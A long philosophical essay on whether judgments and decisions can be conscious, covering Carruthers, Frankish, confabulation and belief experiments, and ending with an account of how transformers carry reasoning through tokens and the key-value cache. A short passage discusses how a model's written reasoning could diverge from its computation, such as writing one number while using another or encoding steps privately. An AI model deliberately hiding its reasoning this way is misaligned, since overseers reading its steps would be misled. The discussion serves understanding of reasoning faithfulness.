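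But Langland-Hassan argues that the meaning of a silent sentence cannot belong to the same mental state as its sound. Suppose a shopper has lost her list and pictures the written word "bananas" to remember what was on it. The picture represents letters, and it helps her because it activates the concept of bananas, which may be a separate state. Likewise, either a silent sentence represents only sounds, or what seems to be one silent sentence is two states that occur together.

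Both options are awkward for Carruthers. If only the sound enters the workspace, the systems for planning and reasoning receive no information about rain until something interprets the sound for them. If the meaning enters as a separate state, the workspace contains something that isn't sensory, and the premise that only sensory events are broadcast needs restating. Carruthers would answer that the brain binds the meaning to the sound, as it binds a tomato's color to its shape. This seems right if the meaning is treated as a property of the sentence, since a sentence can be loud and also mean that it will rain. But then the brain is still broadcasting information about a sentence, which is not, or not yet, a judgment about the weather.

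### Evidence from perception and from confabulation

Carruthers defends the premise partly by arguing that all the evidence for broadcasting concerns sensory information, together with any concepts bound into it. He also argues that the science of working memory supports the premise. People keep something in mind by directing attention to a sensory representation and sustaining it, and he sees no place in this system for purely abstract states.

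The experiments support Carruthers's view less than they seem to, because we would expect most of the evidence to be about perception even if the brain did broadcast some amodal judgments. In the experiments on masked and competing images, researchers can show the same picture many times and compare the trials on which people notice it with the trials on which they don't. It is much harder to give someone the same wordless judgment on every trial and compare brain activity when the judgment is widely available and when it isn't. The argument from working memory is stronger, because it gives a reason why amodal judgments couldn't enter the workspace.

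His other reason is that people confabulate, meaning they unknowingly give false accounts of their own attitudes. In *How we know our own minds*, Carruthers (2009) compared four accounts of how knowing one's own mind relates to knowing other people's. Three allow people to introspect their attitudes. He defended the fourth, on which people know their own attitudes by turning the mindreading faculty on themselves.

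Some of the evidence comes from split-brain patients, like the man who said he was going to get a Coke. In another case, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient known as P.S. a chicken's claw where only his left hemisphere could see it, and a snowy scene where only his right hemisphere could. They asked him to choose related pictures from a set in front of him. He pointed to a chicken with his right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, and to a shovel with his left hand. When they asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere, which produced the explanation, had no information about the snow.

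This is good evidence that a person can invent a reason and mistake it for something they know directly. But P.S.'s speaking hemisphere had lost the connection through which it would normally have received information about why he chose the shovel. His case therefore cannot show that people with intact brains lack direct knowledge of their judgments.

Carruthers puts more weight on studies of ordinary people, and he discusses one group of these studies in the National Humanities Center's *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive...*. In a typical study, students who oppose higher tuition fees write an essay in favor of them. The experimenters lead some students to think they have little choice, for instance by reminding them that they already agreed to take part. The others sign a statement that they are taking part freely. When asked about their views afterward, the students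 who believe they wrote freely report much weaker opposition than before, and some even support higher fees. The other students report no change, although their essays contain equally good arguments.

Students who freely choose to write the essay feel bad, and the feeling fades once they express a view that fits the essay better. If the experimenters first ask how important the issue is, students tend to say it matters little, even if they rated it as very important a few weeks earlier. They then report the same opposition to higher fees as before. Carruthers concludes that students choose whichever answer makes them feel better and then believe it is what they think. If they had direct access to their real opinion, they would know they were lying, which should make them feel worse.

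The students may really change their minds when the experimenters ask them. Carruthers thinks this unlikely, because their views don't shift unless they have a chance to express them, and he sees no plausible way for a question about a belief to create a new one. But he dismisses the possibility too quickly. A question can prompt people to reconsider, and people who feel uneasy about having just argued for higher fees have a motive to find those arguments convincing. The studies fit Carruthers' explanation well, but they don't rule out a real change of mind.

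A philosopher who replied to Carruthers on the same site made the more general point that people can often be wrong about their own thoughts and still know them better than they know anyone else's. Shaun Nichols, Stephen Stich and Alvin Goldman accordingly allow that people sometimes interpret themselves and sometimes know their thoughts directly. Carruthers replies that they need to explain when people use each method, since people confabulate about ordinary thoughts even when they should have been paying attention to them. He also told Ayan that if there were two methods, some disorders should damage only one of them, but that autism and schizophrenia affect people's understanding of both themselves and others.

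### Whether the mindreading faculty reads the whole workspace

Carruthers reasons that if judgments entered the workspace, the mindreading faculty would receive them along with everything else there, and people could know their judgments without interpreting themselves. Since the evidence from confabulation suggests that they can't, he concludes that judgments never enter the workspace.

Peters accepts for the sake of argument that people know their attitudes only by interpretation, but he rejects the first of these steps because the mindreading faculty may take in only part of what the workspace contains. Carruthers' own theory makes this plausible. He argues that the faculty evolved to work out mental states from behavior, images and inner speech, and that it takes in only what it needs for this. If a person's own judgments aren't among its inputs, they could be in the workspace without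 the faculty detecting them.

Carruthers can appeal to the definition of the workspace, on which its contents are available to every connected system, but a system may fail to use information that is available to it. He could also say that a faculty for working out what people think would surely use their actual judgments, which is plausible but a guess about evolution. His more direct answer is that nobody has produced evidence that the brain broadcasts attitudes without first putting them into sensory form, and this makes the argument depend again on the perceptual experiments. So if Peters is right, everything Carruthers says about confabulation could be true without showing what the workspace contains.

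Peters also distinguishes having access to a belief from knowing that one has it. To know that she believes it will rain, a person needs the concept of belief and has to apply it to herself, but she can use the belief without doing either. This distinction also weakens the second step. Even if the mindreading faculty received the information that it will rain, it might not receive the information that the person judges this, rather than supposing or imagining it, and so would still have to interpret.

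### Inference, experience and the brain

Peters bases a different objection on how freely people combine their beliefs. Suppose someone knows that Jack has more money than Jill, and remembers hearing from a reliable friend that Jill has more than James. If asked whether Jack or James has more, they infer that Jack does, and they can give both beliefs as their reasons. Peters argues that this requires the beliefs to be available to one another, and that beliefs people can both reason with and report are probably in the workspace.

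Carruthers answers that such beliefs interact through images and inner speech, which represent their contents in the workspace. Peters objects that this leads to a regress if it applies to every belief, and that autistic children who struggle to attribute beliefs can still draw such inferences. Carruthers allows that some attitudes interact directly, and limits his claim to attitudes that are widely available. It also helps his position that beliefs can combine freely without being available everywhere at once.

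Peters also cites a study in which DeWall and colleagues (2008) gave people logic puzzles. Those who had to count how often the word "time" occurred in a song did worse than people with no extra task. Those who had to suppress thoughts of a former partner, which was supposed to keep unconscious processes busy, solved slightly more puzzles than people with no extra task. Seeing words connected with logic, which should have prepared any unconscious system that does the reasoning, did not improve people's performance. Peters infers that the attitudes involved in logical reasoning are conscious.

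But these results also fit Carruthers' view. Counting words in a song uses attention and probably inner speech, and on his account people need both to combine the contents of their beliefs. When people suppress thoughts of a former partner, the unconscious processes that detect those thoughts may not be the ones they use to solve logic puzzles.

Some philosophers appeal to a distinctive experience of thinking. The best-known example in Jorba and Vicente's *Cognitive Phenomenology, Access to Contents, and Inner Speech* is Galen Strawson's contrast between hearing words one understands and hearing words one doesn't. The two feel different even if the sounds are closely matched. In another example, from Christopher Peacocke, someone walking down a corridor says silently, "The meeting!" They may be remembering that they have a meeting, realizing that they need to arrange one, or working out why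 they are in a bad mood. The words sound the same each time, but the experience seems to differ.

Jorba and Vicente use this idea to explain how the contents of thoughts become available to control what people do. They argue that in perception, people normally gain access to information by experiencing it. If people also experience the contents of their thoughts, the same explanation applies to thinking. Philosophers who deny that people experience these contents need another explanation.

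Carruthers' explanation is that the contents become available because the brain binds them to sounds or images. In the Brains Blog post, he says that concepts can affect what an experience is like without being part of what it is like. For instance, understanding a sentence may change which sounds stand out. Strawson's and Peacocke's examples would not refute his premise in any case, since both involve words. A better counterexample would be a definite thought without words or images, which some of Hurlburt and Heavey's participants reported. Carruthers' theory implies that these people inferred what they were thinking from their situation and behavior without noticing. That is possible, but it makes his view hard to test by asking people about their experience.

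In 2001, Joni Wallis, Kathleen Anderson and Earl Miller reported recordings from the brains of monkeys trained to respond either when two pictures matched or when they differed, with a cue indicating which rule applied. Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a region that workspace theorists associate with broadcasting, fired according to the rule, whichever pictures the monkeys saw and whichever kind of cue they received, so the region evidently holds some abstract information. But that information may only have guided the monkeys' attention and choice of response, and Carruthers already accepts that unconscious goals do this. To refute him, researchers would have to show that an abstract content reached memory, planning and report together without any image or inner speech to carry it.

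## The argument that an inner utterance lacks the causal role of a judgment

Carruthers accepts that the brain can broadcast a silent "It will rain today", but he denies that saying it is ever a judgment, because he thinks that saying a sentence silently doesn't do what a judgment does. His argument has five steps:

1. A judgment that p settles whether p, with no further reasoning about whether p.
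2. Saying "p" silently has this effect only after the thinker has interpreted the sentence and combined the interpretation with other attitudes, such as the belief that she has judged that p.
3. So saying "p" silently is not the judgment that p.
4. The brain does not broadcast the event that does settle whether p.
5. So no event is both conscious and a judgment.

Step 1 is fairly uncontroversial. *The Opacity of Mind and Experiments on Intuition, Meditation, and Free Will* (Rimkevičius, 2019) also takes a judgment to be whatever ends a person's reasoning about a factual question and produces a belief. Step 5 assumes that an event is conscious only if the brain broadcasts it. It also needs an exception for judgments embedded in perception, such as seeing something as a tomato. This is why Carruthers (2011) concludes that there are "hardly any kinds" of conscious attitude, rather than none.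 Most of the disagreement is about step 2.

### Deciding to open a window

Carruthers first used this argument about decisions, in *The Illusion of Conscious Will* (2007). The psychologist Daniel Wegner had claimed that people learn of their own decisions by interpreting themselves. Carruthers found this promising but incomplete. Many psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2), and slow thinking often uses inner speech. So a silent "I'll do it" might be a conscious decision, even if most decisions are unconscious. Carruthers tried to rule this out by asking what something must do to count as a decision.

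Suppose a woman in a stuffy room decides to open the window now. She gets up and opens it without reconsidering. If she instead decides to buy a book on the way home, she may still have to work out which shop sells it, but not whether to buy it.

Now suppose she silently says, "I'll open the window", and then opens it. She may have already decided to, in which case the sentence only reports her decision. If the sentence does make a difference, Carruthers thinks it does so indirectly. She hears it and comes to believe that she has decided to open the window. That belief, together with her desire to do what she has decided to do, leads her to open it. But then she has reasoned about whether to open the window after saying the sentence, even if quickly and unconsciously, so the sentence did not settle the matter and was not the decision.

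*Mental imagery and the illusion of conscious will* (Rimkevičius, 2021) supports the same conclusion with another example. Someone has to answer a question aloud with yes or no, and first says "yes" silently. They may still answer no, perhaps because they then imagine the bad consequences of saying yes. Or they may have already decided to answer no, and said "yes" silently only to check that they didn't want to change their mind. Rimkevičius infers that a silent "yes" is evidence of a decision but cannot be one by itself.

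This shows only that some silent utterances aren't decisions. People get married by saying "I do", even though an actor who says it in a rehearsal doesn't. To show that no silent utterance is a decision, Carruthers needs his claim about how the words produce their effects.

### Why the argument is weaker for judgments

Carruthers extended the argument to judgments in *The Opacity of Mind*. As Peters describes it, someone considers several hypotheses about the weather, pictures a rainy day and silently says, "It will rain today." Carruthers grants that this resembles a judgment, but a person can silently say those words without judging that it will rain. He holds that further reasoning is always needed before the words settle the question or lead to action. The person's mindreading faculty interprets the words, and that interpretation determines whether they then function like a belief or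 like a supposition.

So the person hears the sentence, takes herself to have judged that it will rain, and therefore picks up an umbrella. The last step is harder to explain here than in the window example. People often want to stick to their decisions, so believing that they have decided to do something gives them a motive to do it. But believing that they have judged that it will rain gives them at most evidence that it will. The person could reason that her judgments about the weather are usually right, so it will probably rain, but people rarely seem to treat their own judgments this way.

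She could also simply believe the sentence. When a passenger hears an announcement that the next stop is Baltimore, she can start gathering her bags without thinking about the announcer's state of mind, let alone her own. If people can believe their silent sentences this directly, they don't need to believe that they have judged anything.

Someone who simply believes the sentence "It will rain today" already has the belief that a judgment would have given her. But simply believing the sentence "I'll open the window" doesn't give her the intention that a decision would, only the belief that she will open it. A man on a diet, for example, may believe that he will eat the cake without having decided to.

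Carruthers could reply that the announcement is not the passenger's judgment, although she believes it immediately. She judges when she accepts what she has heard, and a silent sentence may likewise be only something the person goes on to accept. However, the silent sentence is an event in the person's own mind, and on Carruthers' account the brain attaches a meaning to the sound before broadcasting it, so the person has already understood the sentence when it enters the workspace. If the systems for planning and reasoning then treat rain as settled, with no separate act of acceptance, the broadcast sentence has done what a judgment does. Besides interpretation, Step 2 therefore requires that acceptance always come later and involve further reasoning.

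### Whether understanding a sentence brings belief

Descartes held that people first understand a claim and then accept or reject it. Spinoza held that understanding a claim already involves accepting it, and that rejecting it takes a further step. The psychologists Daniel Gilbert, Romin Tafarodi and Patrick Malone tested these two views in *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read* (1993).

Participants read reports of two robberies as the text moved across a screen. The experimenters told them that statements in black were true and statements in red were false. In one report the false statements made the crime sound worse, and in the other they made it sound less serious. Some participants also had to watch for a particular digit among numbers moving across the screen. Everyone then recommended prison sentences of up to 20 years. Participants who only had to read recommended about 7 years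 for the robber whose crime the false statements made sound worse, and about 6 for the other. Distracted participants recommended about 11 and 6 years, respectively.

This is what one would expect if Spinoza was right and distracted participants accepted the false statements on understanding them, then had too little attention left to reject them. But distraction may instead have kept them from remembering which statements were red. Someone who has forgotten that a statement was false may reasonably assume that a crime report is accurate. Participants would then have inferred that the statements were true later, when choosing a prison sentence, rather than believed them on understanding them.

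In *Believe It or Not*, Uri Hasson, Joseph Simmons and Alexander Todorov (2005) challenged Spinoza's view that people automatically believe whatever they understand. They suspected that the earlier results depended on statements that are uninformative when false. Learning that a man does *not* walk barefoot to work tells us almost nothing about him, but learning that he does not own a television is informative. In their first experiment, interrupting participants made them worse at remembering that a statement was false only when knowing it was false was uninformative. If Spinoza were right, the interruption should have impaired their memory for both kinds of statement.

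In the second experiment, participants read a statement and then decided as fast as they could whether a string of letters was a word. They recognized words that the statement implied faster if the experimenters had told them it was true than if the experimenters had said it was false or had not said either way. This suggests that people who didn't know whether a statement was true could understand it without believing it. Recognition speed is an indirect measure of belief, though, since people might think less about what a statement implies when they are unsure of it, even if they lean toward believing it.

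Defenders of silent judgment need only claim that some silent sentences bring belief without further reasoning. Spinoza's view is stronger. It implies that the nervous passenger who silently says that the plane will crash believes it every time, and so does someone who says it only as a supposition. Hasson and colleagues' results are compatible with the weaker claim, because they show only that people can understand a sentence without believing it, not that believing always takes reasoning. Whether people accept a sentence immediately might depend on how certain it feels, as Munroe suggests, or on whether they have any reason to doubt it.

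Neither experiment tested inner speech. Participants read sentences that someone else had written and were told which were true. People may accept their own silent sentences more readily because these often express what they already think. They may be more cautious when they are only trying out an idea.

### Interpretations that are judgments themselves

Peters points out that when the mindreading faculty interprets a silent sentence, the result is itself a judgment, for instance that the person has judged that it will rain. Carruthers had written that attitudes always interact indirectly, through images and inner speech. If so, this new judgment could affect the person's other attitudes only by producing another silent sentence. The faculty would have to interpret that sentence too, producing another judgment, and so on, and the person would never get as far as acting, for example by reaching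 for an umbrella. Peters concludes that some attitudes must interact directly.

Carruthers accepts this and limits his claim to attitudes that are widely available. That stops the regress, but he now allows that hearing a sentence in inner speech can directly produce a judgment about what the person thinks. He therefore needs to explain why it could not directly produce a judgment about the weather instead. People constantly form beliefs about the world from what others tell them, so some part of the mind must be able to get from a sentence to a belief about what it describes.

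Peters also considers whether images and silent sentences might affect a person's attitudes without any interpretation of the attitude behind them. He argues that this would not help Carruthers, for two reasons. The mindreading faculty has direct access to a person's images, so it would gain direct access to her attitudes through them, which Carruthers denies it has. And if an image led directly to inferences and decisions, as a belief does, there would be little reason to deny that it was an attitude.

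The second reason is more convincing. A silent sentence might function as a judgment without any sign that it does, so the faculty could detect the sentence and still have to infer whether the person was judging or supposing. But if the sentence has all the effects of a judgment, refusing to call it one looks arbitrary.

Peters cites a study by Scott and colleagues (1996) to show that reasoning doesn't depend on mindreading. They gave autistic children and a control group two kinds of reasoning problem. One required combining relations, such as inferring from "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C" that A is bigger than C. The other required analogies of the form "X is to Y as P is to Q". The children also took the Sally-Anne test, in which Sally puts a marble in one place and Anne moves it while Sally is away. To predict where Sally will look, a child has to understand that Sally has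 a false belief.

Most of the autistic children failed the Sally-Anne test, but they performed about as well as the control group on both kinds of reasoning. To make sure the children weren't guessing, the researchers asked them to justify each answer, and the groups' justifications did not differ significantly. Peters argues that the children's beliefs must have been widely available, since the children reasoned with them and reported them. If such beliefs could interact only through images that the children had to interpret as expressing beliefs, the autistic children should have done worse.

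This is good evidence that people don't have to attribute a judgment to themselves each time they use the content of a silent sentence. But the Sally-Anne test requires a child to understand that someone can believe something false, and a child who doesn't understand this may still be able to tell that she is claiming something rather than pretending. Peters mentions that rats and pigeons can also combine relations in this way, so such reasoning may not require broadcasting. He answers that the children could also give their reasons, but they might have done so partly by repeating what the problem said. The study also doesn't directly show whether the children used inner speech.

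Peters' other evidence is the logic-puzzle study by DeWall and colleagues. A test after the puzzles showed that participants who had suppressed thoughts of a former partner could still easily bring that person to mind, so the suppression had probably occupied some unconscious process throughout. But the study didn't test whether people had to interpret their silent sentences before using them, so it provides little evidence about step 2.

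### Frankish's second level of mind

Frankish agrees with much of Carruthers' account of how inner utterances work but still thinks some of them are judgments. *Mind and Supermind* (2004) describes two levels of human thought. The basic mind consists of beliefs and desires that guide behavior automatically and mostly without awareness. The "supermind" consists of conscious attitudes that people adopt by making commitments, which Frankish calls premising policies in the chapter *Superbelief and the supermind*. Believing at this level that it will rain means having a policy of using that claim as a premise in conscious reasoning.

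For example, someone considers the clouds and the forecast, then silently says, "It will rain today." By saying this, she commits herself to reasoning from that claim, and when she later thinks about the picnic, she starts from the premise that it will rain. On Frankish's view, saying the sentence was her judgment because that was how she committed herself.

She sticks to the commitment because, at the basic level, she believes she has made it and wants to keep it. So the silent sentence does depend on other attitudes, as Carruthers claims. In "Dual systems and dual attitudes" (2012), Frankish answers that second-level attitudes are "virtual" and partly realized in basic ones. By comparison, a program that imitates a calculator really does add numbers, although it does so through the computer's own operations. In the same way, the basic beliefs and desires partly constitute a conscious judgment,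 so they do not compete with it. Toribio describes the relation as supervenience, which means that two people could not differ in their second-level beliefs without differing at the basic level.

Frankish (2013), in *Getting to the heart of the dual-systems distinction*, describes how such thinking might work. As on Carruthers' account, the brain broadcasts a silent sentence together with its meaning. A rehearsed statement may then generate a belief, a question may prompt an answer, and an instruction may prompt a decision. The result may lead the person to say something else silently, and the cycle repeats. Frankish holds that deliberate thinking consists partly of these automatic processes but is also something the person does intentionally.

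If a rehearsed statement only generates a belief, it seems to be an input to judgment. Frankish can accept this at the basic level and still hold that saying the sentence was a judgment at the second level. His view therefore depends on whether the second level contains real judgments.

Carruthers gives two reasons for doubting this. One is that people do not ordinarily recognize such levels. They think that a judgment settles a question by itself, not by way of other beliefs and desires. In his 2009 article, Carruthers accordingly allows that slow, deliberate thinking includes events that people can introspect, such as inner speech, but denies that any of these events are attitudes.

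The appeal to common sense is fairly weak, because people can make judgments without a correct theory of how judgments work. But Carruthers could fairly add that a commitment to reason from a claim differs from a judgment that it is true. A lawyer may decide to reason from the premise that her client is innocent while thinking him guilty. Frankish would need to show that the relevant commitments differ from the lawyer's, perhaps because the person makes them only to get at the truth.

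Carruthers' other reason is that the basic-level processes that give the silent sentence its effects occur after the person has said it, and what realizes an event cannot come after the event. If these processes are part of the judgment, the judgment was not complete when the sentence was. If they are only effects of the sentence, they cannot constitute the judgment.

This is a good objection to the claim that later reasoning turns an earlier sentence into a judgment. But Frankish could say that the judgment consists of the sentence and attitudes the person already had, such as the desire to keep her commitments. The boss's "You're fired" takes effect at once because of existing rules, even if the employee clears his desk later. Likewise, the person may commit herself when she says the sentence, and her later reasoning may just carry out that commitment.

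The two cases also differ in what the later reasoning is about. The woman at the window reasons that she has decided to open it and wants to do what she has decided, so she should open it. She is reasoning about whether to open the window. The person who silently says that it will rain may later reason that she has committed herself to this premise and should therefore use it. She is reasoning about her commitment, not about whether it will rain, and she doesn't look at the clouds again or reconsider the forecast. Her silent sentence may therefore have settled the question in the sense that step 1 requires. Carruthers could object, with some force, that the question remains open if her willingness to use the premise depends on a desire she might lack. But even ordinary judgments can fail to guide people's later reasoning, as in the case of the woman who judged that foreign degrees were equally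 good but did not believe it.

Rimkevičius is skeptical of such proposals. He argues that anyone who says a conscious image or silent sentence sometimes functions as a decision needs to explain when it does. If it does so only together with other events, they also need to explain how people become aware of those events. And if they revise the concept of a decision, they need to show that the revised concept can serve the same purposes as the old one. Frankish's account meets the first demand, since it holds that a silent sentence functions as a decision or judgment when the person commits herself by saying it. It explains less well how people become aware of the other events involved, because the beliefs and desires that sustain the commitment may be unconscious.

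### Whether an unconscious event settles the question

Even if silent sentences are never judgments, judgments might still be conscious in some other way. Shepherd's *The apparent illusion of conscious deciding* uses Alfred Mele's account of decisions, which makes this possibility clear. According to Mele, deciding is a momentary mental act of assenting to a plan, and a person decides consciously if she is aware of this act from the moment it begins. The act is not the same as silently saying "I'll do it". If judging involves a similar act of assent, someone could accept Carruthers' first three steps and still reject his conclusion that judgments are unconscious.

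Carruthers cites evidence that people are wrong about their own decisions. In a study by Brasil-Neto and colleagues (1992), participants heard a click and moved whichever index finger they chose. The click came from a magnetic stimulator, which in some trials acted on the part of the brain that controls movement. When participants moved within 200 milliseconds, they moved the finger on the side opposite the stimulation 80 percent of the time, but were not aware of any influence. Carruthers takes this to show that the stimulation moved their fingers and that they wrongly thought they had decided to move them.

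Shepherd argues that the study doesn't support this. The stimulation had no effect on which finger participants chose if they took longer than 200 milliseconds, and the researchers did not report exactly what participants said about their decisions. A later study by Selen and colleagues (2012) found that people's arm reflexes became stronger as they got closer to deciding which way some dots were moving. This suggests that the brain prepares movements while it is still deciding. The stimulation may therefore have pushed participants further toward a finger they were already about to choose. They could have decided consciously without being aware of this influence.

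Rimkevičius relies mainly on more recent experiments. Schlegel and colleagues (2015) hypnotized participants and instructed them to squeeze a ball whenever they saw a semicircle. After waking them, the researchers said that a machine might make their muscles contract. Most participants later said that the machine had made them squeeze the ball, although it had done nothing. Their brain activity did not differ significantly from when they squeezed the ball on explicit instruction. Olson and colleagues (2016) had participants choose a number between 0 and 100 inside a fake brain scanner. When the researchers said that the machine could influence thoughts, participants felt less in control of their choice, and some reported that a number had been put into their mind.

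These results show that a misleading story can make people disown things they did themselves, but not that people never know directly what they have decided. Hypnosis may have interfered with such knowledge, although Rimkevičius knows of no evidence that it did. Squeezing a ball in response to a hypnotic instruction is also an odd example of a decision, since participants may never have considered whether to do it.

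People sometimes report decisions that they haven't acted on, which seems to leave them with no behavior to interpret. Matsuhashi and Hallett (2008) asked participants to extend a finger every 5 to 10 seconds, but to hold back if they heard a tone after deciding to move. They often held back, and at least some of those times they had probably already decided to move. Rimkevičius suggests that they had imagined the movement and treated the image as a sign that they had decided. If he is right, people without mental images should report fewer intentions that they haven't acted on, but he knew of no study that had tested this.

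This evidence is about decisions about what to do, and Shepherd points out that Carruthers might be right about judgments but wrong about decisions. Someone who mistakenly thinks a machine squeezed the ball is wrong about what caused their movement. To test the view that judgments are unconscious, researchers would need cases in which people have settled whether something is true but mistakenly think they haven't.

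## How a written reasoning step affects what a transformer does next

Researchers can't record everything that happens in a person's brain between a silent sentence and its effects, but they can record every number a language model computes between one written step and the next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that repeatedly combines information from different positions in a text. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it processes text, and these stay fixed while the model answers. So when a model writes "17 × 20 = 340" and then uses the 340, the only things that have changed are the text, which is longer, and the stored results of processing it.

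### From text to the next token

Suppose a model is working out 17 × 24 and has written "17 × 20 =" so far. Suppose also that each number and symbol is one token, although some models split numbers into smaller pieces. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) by adding a vector for the token to a vector for its position. Position matters because "17 − 20" and "20 − 17" contain the same tokens in a different order.

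The vectors then go through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, attention brings information from earlier positions to each position, and a feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. The layer adds its results to the vectors it received, so the information already in them can survive. Activations are the numbers the network computes along the way, and a forward pass is one run through all the layers.

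Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, give the standard formula for attention. The network multiplies the vector at each position i by three tables of weights to get a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. Roughly, the query determines what position i retrieves, the keys determine where it retrieves from, and the values are what it gets. For each position j up to and including i:

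sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + exp(sᵢ₂) + … + exp(sᵢᵢ))

yᵢ = W(aᵢ₁v₁ + aᵢ₂v₂ + … + aᵢᵢvᵢ)

The score sᵢⱼ measures how well the query at i matches the key at j. The network computes qᵢ · kⱼ by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Dividing by the square root of d, the number of entries in each key, keeps long lists from producing extreme scores. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power of the score, which makes every result positive. Dividing each result by the total of all the results gives attention weights aᵢⱼ that add up to 1. The output yᵢ is the average of the values, weighted by aᵢⱼ, then multiplied by another table of weights, W.

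For example, if the equals sign had scores of 2, 0, 2 and 0 for "17", "×", "20" and itself, the attention weights would be about 0.44, 0.06, 0.44 and 0.06. The output would come mostly from the two numbers. Each layer does several of these calculations, called attention heads, in parallel. Because the sums stop at i, no position receives information from later ones.

After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from the vector at the final position, h. In the version that Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) use in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, the probability of a token u is:

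p(u) = exp(wᵤ · h) / (exp(w₁ · h) + … + exp(wₘ · h))

Here m is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary, and wᵤ is a list of weights for the token u. The better wᵤ matches h, the more probable u is. A program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

### From writing 340 to using it

This account is simplified, since a real network spreads such work over many heads and layers. At the equals sign in "17 × 20 =", attention brings in information about 17 and 20, and the network computes the product over several layers. The final vector gives "340" a probability of perhaps 0.98, and the program samples it. The network therefore did the multiplication at the equals sign, before "340" was in the text.

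On the next pass, "340" enters the first layer as the same list of numbers that would represent it in a phone bill, plus its position. Attention then adds information from the context, for instance that this 340 is the product of 17 and 20. The model then writes "17 × 4 = 68".

To start the final sum, the model has to write 340 a second time. An attention head whose query matches the key at the first "340" can retrieve the value there, which makes "340" the most probable next token. Once the text ends in "340 + 68 =", attention brings information about both numbers to the last equals sign, and the network computes 408.

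### The token and the cache

One step can affect a later one in two ways. First, the token it produces re-enters the network at the first layer. Second, the program stores the keys and values from every layer at every earlier position in a key-value cache, which later passes can read through attention.

The token carries little information, since it is a single choice from the vocabulary. It doesn't record how close "350" came to being the most probable answer, for example. The cache holds far more, often thousands of numbers for each position, but attention in each layer can retrieve only what earlier layers computed. If the network first reaches a result in layer 30, later positions can read it from the cache only from layer 31 on. The model has to write the result down to work on it from the first layer.

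The two routes can also carry different information. If an experimenter changes the written "340" to "350", the activations at the equals sign before it stay the same, because no position receives information from later ones. Those activations may still represent 340, so later passes could get 350 from the token and 340 from the cache. Changing a written step therefore doesn't necessarily remove the result the network had computed.

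If someone deleted the cache, the program could rebuild it by running the network over the same tokens with the same weights. In an ordinary run, the tokens and weights therefore determine everything in the cache. But the cache may still contain information that isn't written in the text, just as "17 × 24" determines the answer 408 without including it.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their company, Anthropic, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They told it to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence, "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They used a method for reading words from activations and found "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven" at a position in the middle of "crookedly".

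The researchers also showed that the model can use activations from earlier positions without any change in the text. They told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, then added a pattern representing lightning to the activations at the user's message. They also wrote the start of its answer, which said that it had detected a thought. The model then named the thought as "lightning", which it hadn't mentioned before. Across many concepts, it named the implanted one about 54 percent of the time. This rate fell to 9 percent when the researchers disabled the 1 percent of middle-layer attention heads that best relay such patterns, but disabling the same number of random heads didn't lower it.

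This is strong evidence that the cache route can affect what a model says. It doesn't show how often a model's ordinary reasoning relies on information the model never writes down, because the researchers put the lightning there themselves.

### When the draw settles the matter

Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that the forward pass is deterministic, while the choice of token is often random. A written step can therefore settle something that the activations left open. Suppose a model solving 17 × 24 has written "17 ×" and gives "20" a probability of 0.5 and "25" a probability of 0.4, since it could also calculate 17 × 25 and subtract 17. The sampled token determines which method it uses. If that token is "20", every later pass will have it as input, even though the activations did not determine that choice.

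The same can happen with a factual claim. A model that is about to say whether 391 is prime might give "yes" a probability of 0.55 and "no" a probability of 0.45. If the program draws "no", the model may then look for factors and find that 391 is 17 × 23. If it draws "yes", the model may go on to defend the mistake. The written answer would look the same if its probability had been 0.99.

A program can avoid randomness by always choosing the most probable token, but then a lead of 0.51 to 0.49 produces the same text as certainty. The probabilities also don't simply measure the model's opinion. They may be split between "340" and "three hundred and forty", which differ only in wording, and a model copying a user's false statement may give every word a probability close to 1.

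### State over Tokens

In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) propose that reasoning tokens are the state of a computation, stored outside the network. A state is the information a process needs to continue, such as the positions of the pieces in a paused chess game. They contrast the tokens with the "reasoning text", their term for the same tokens as a person reads them in English.

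Their main analogy is someone trying to solve a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory of it every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. They would probably write down intermediate results but not every calculation, and they might use private abbreviations that an observer would misread. Levy and colleagues express the process as

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where S₀ is the user's input, Sₖ is the text after k further tokens, M is one run of the model including the choice of a token, and ⊕ means adding that token to the end.

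They use the Catalan numbers to show how such a state can mislead a reader. The sequence begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and a program can calculate each number from the ones before it. Another program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 from every number it reads. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and work just as well. A third could calculate two numbers at a time and write only the second. Similarly, a model could write "350" and treat it as 340, or carry out steps without writing them down.

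That shows what is possible, not what models usually do. Levy and colleagues themselves suggest that training on ordinary language may lead models to use words in roughly their ordinary meanings, since a private code would take extra computation. Their framework also leaves open whether any written step is a judgment, since something can be a state without being anyone's judgment, like the record of a chess game.

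Their boldest claim is that only the tokens carry information from one pass to the next. They know about the cache but discount it because a model can recompute it from the tokens. This is right as a claim about information, and the random draws strengthen it. No activation contains the outcome of a draw before the program makes it, and afterward the model can recover the outcome only from the text.

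The claim is misleading as a description of causes, though. When a program uses a cache, a later pass reads numbers that an earlier pass computed. In the lightning experiment, different stored activations led to a different answer even though the text was the same. Recomputing the cache from that text would have removed the lightning from the stored activations.

The whiteboard analogy makes the model seem more forgetful than it is, even when the model runs without a cache. A closer analogy would be a person who, after each loss of memory, rereads the board from the beginning and, at each word, has the same thoughts as before, including ones they never wrote down. This person depends on the board but can also use those unwritten thoughts.

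### What written steps add to the computation

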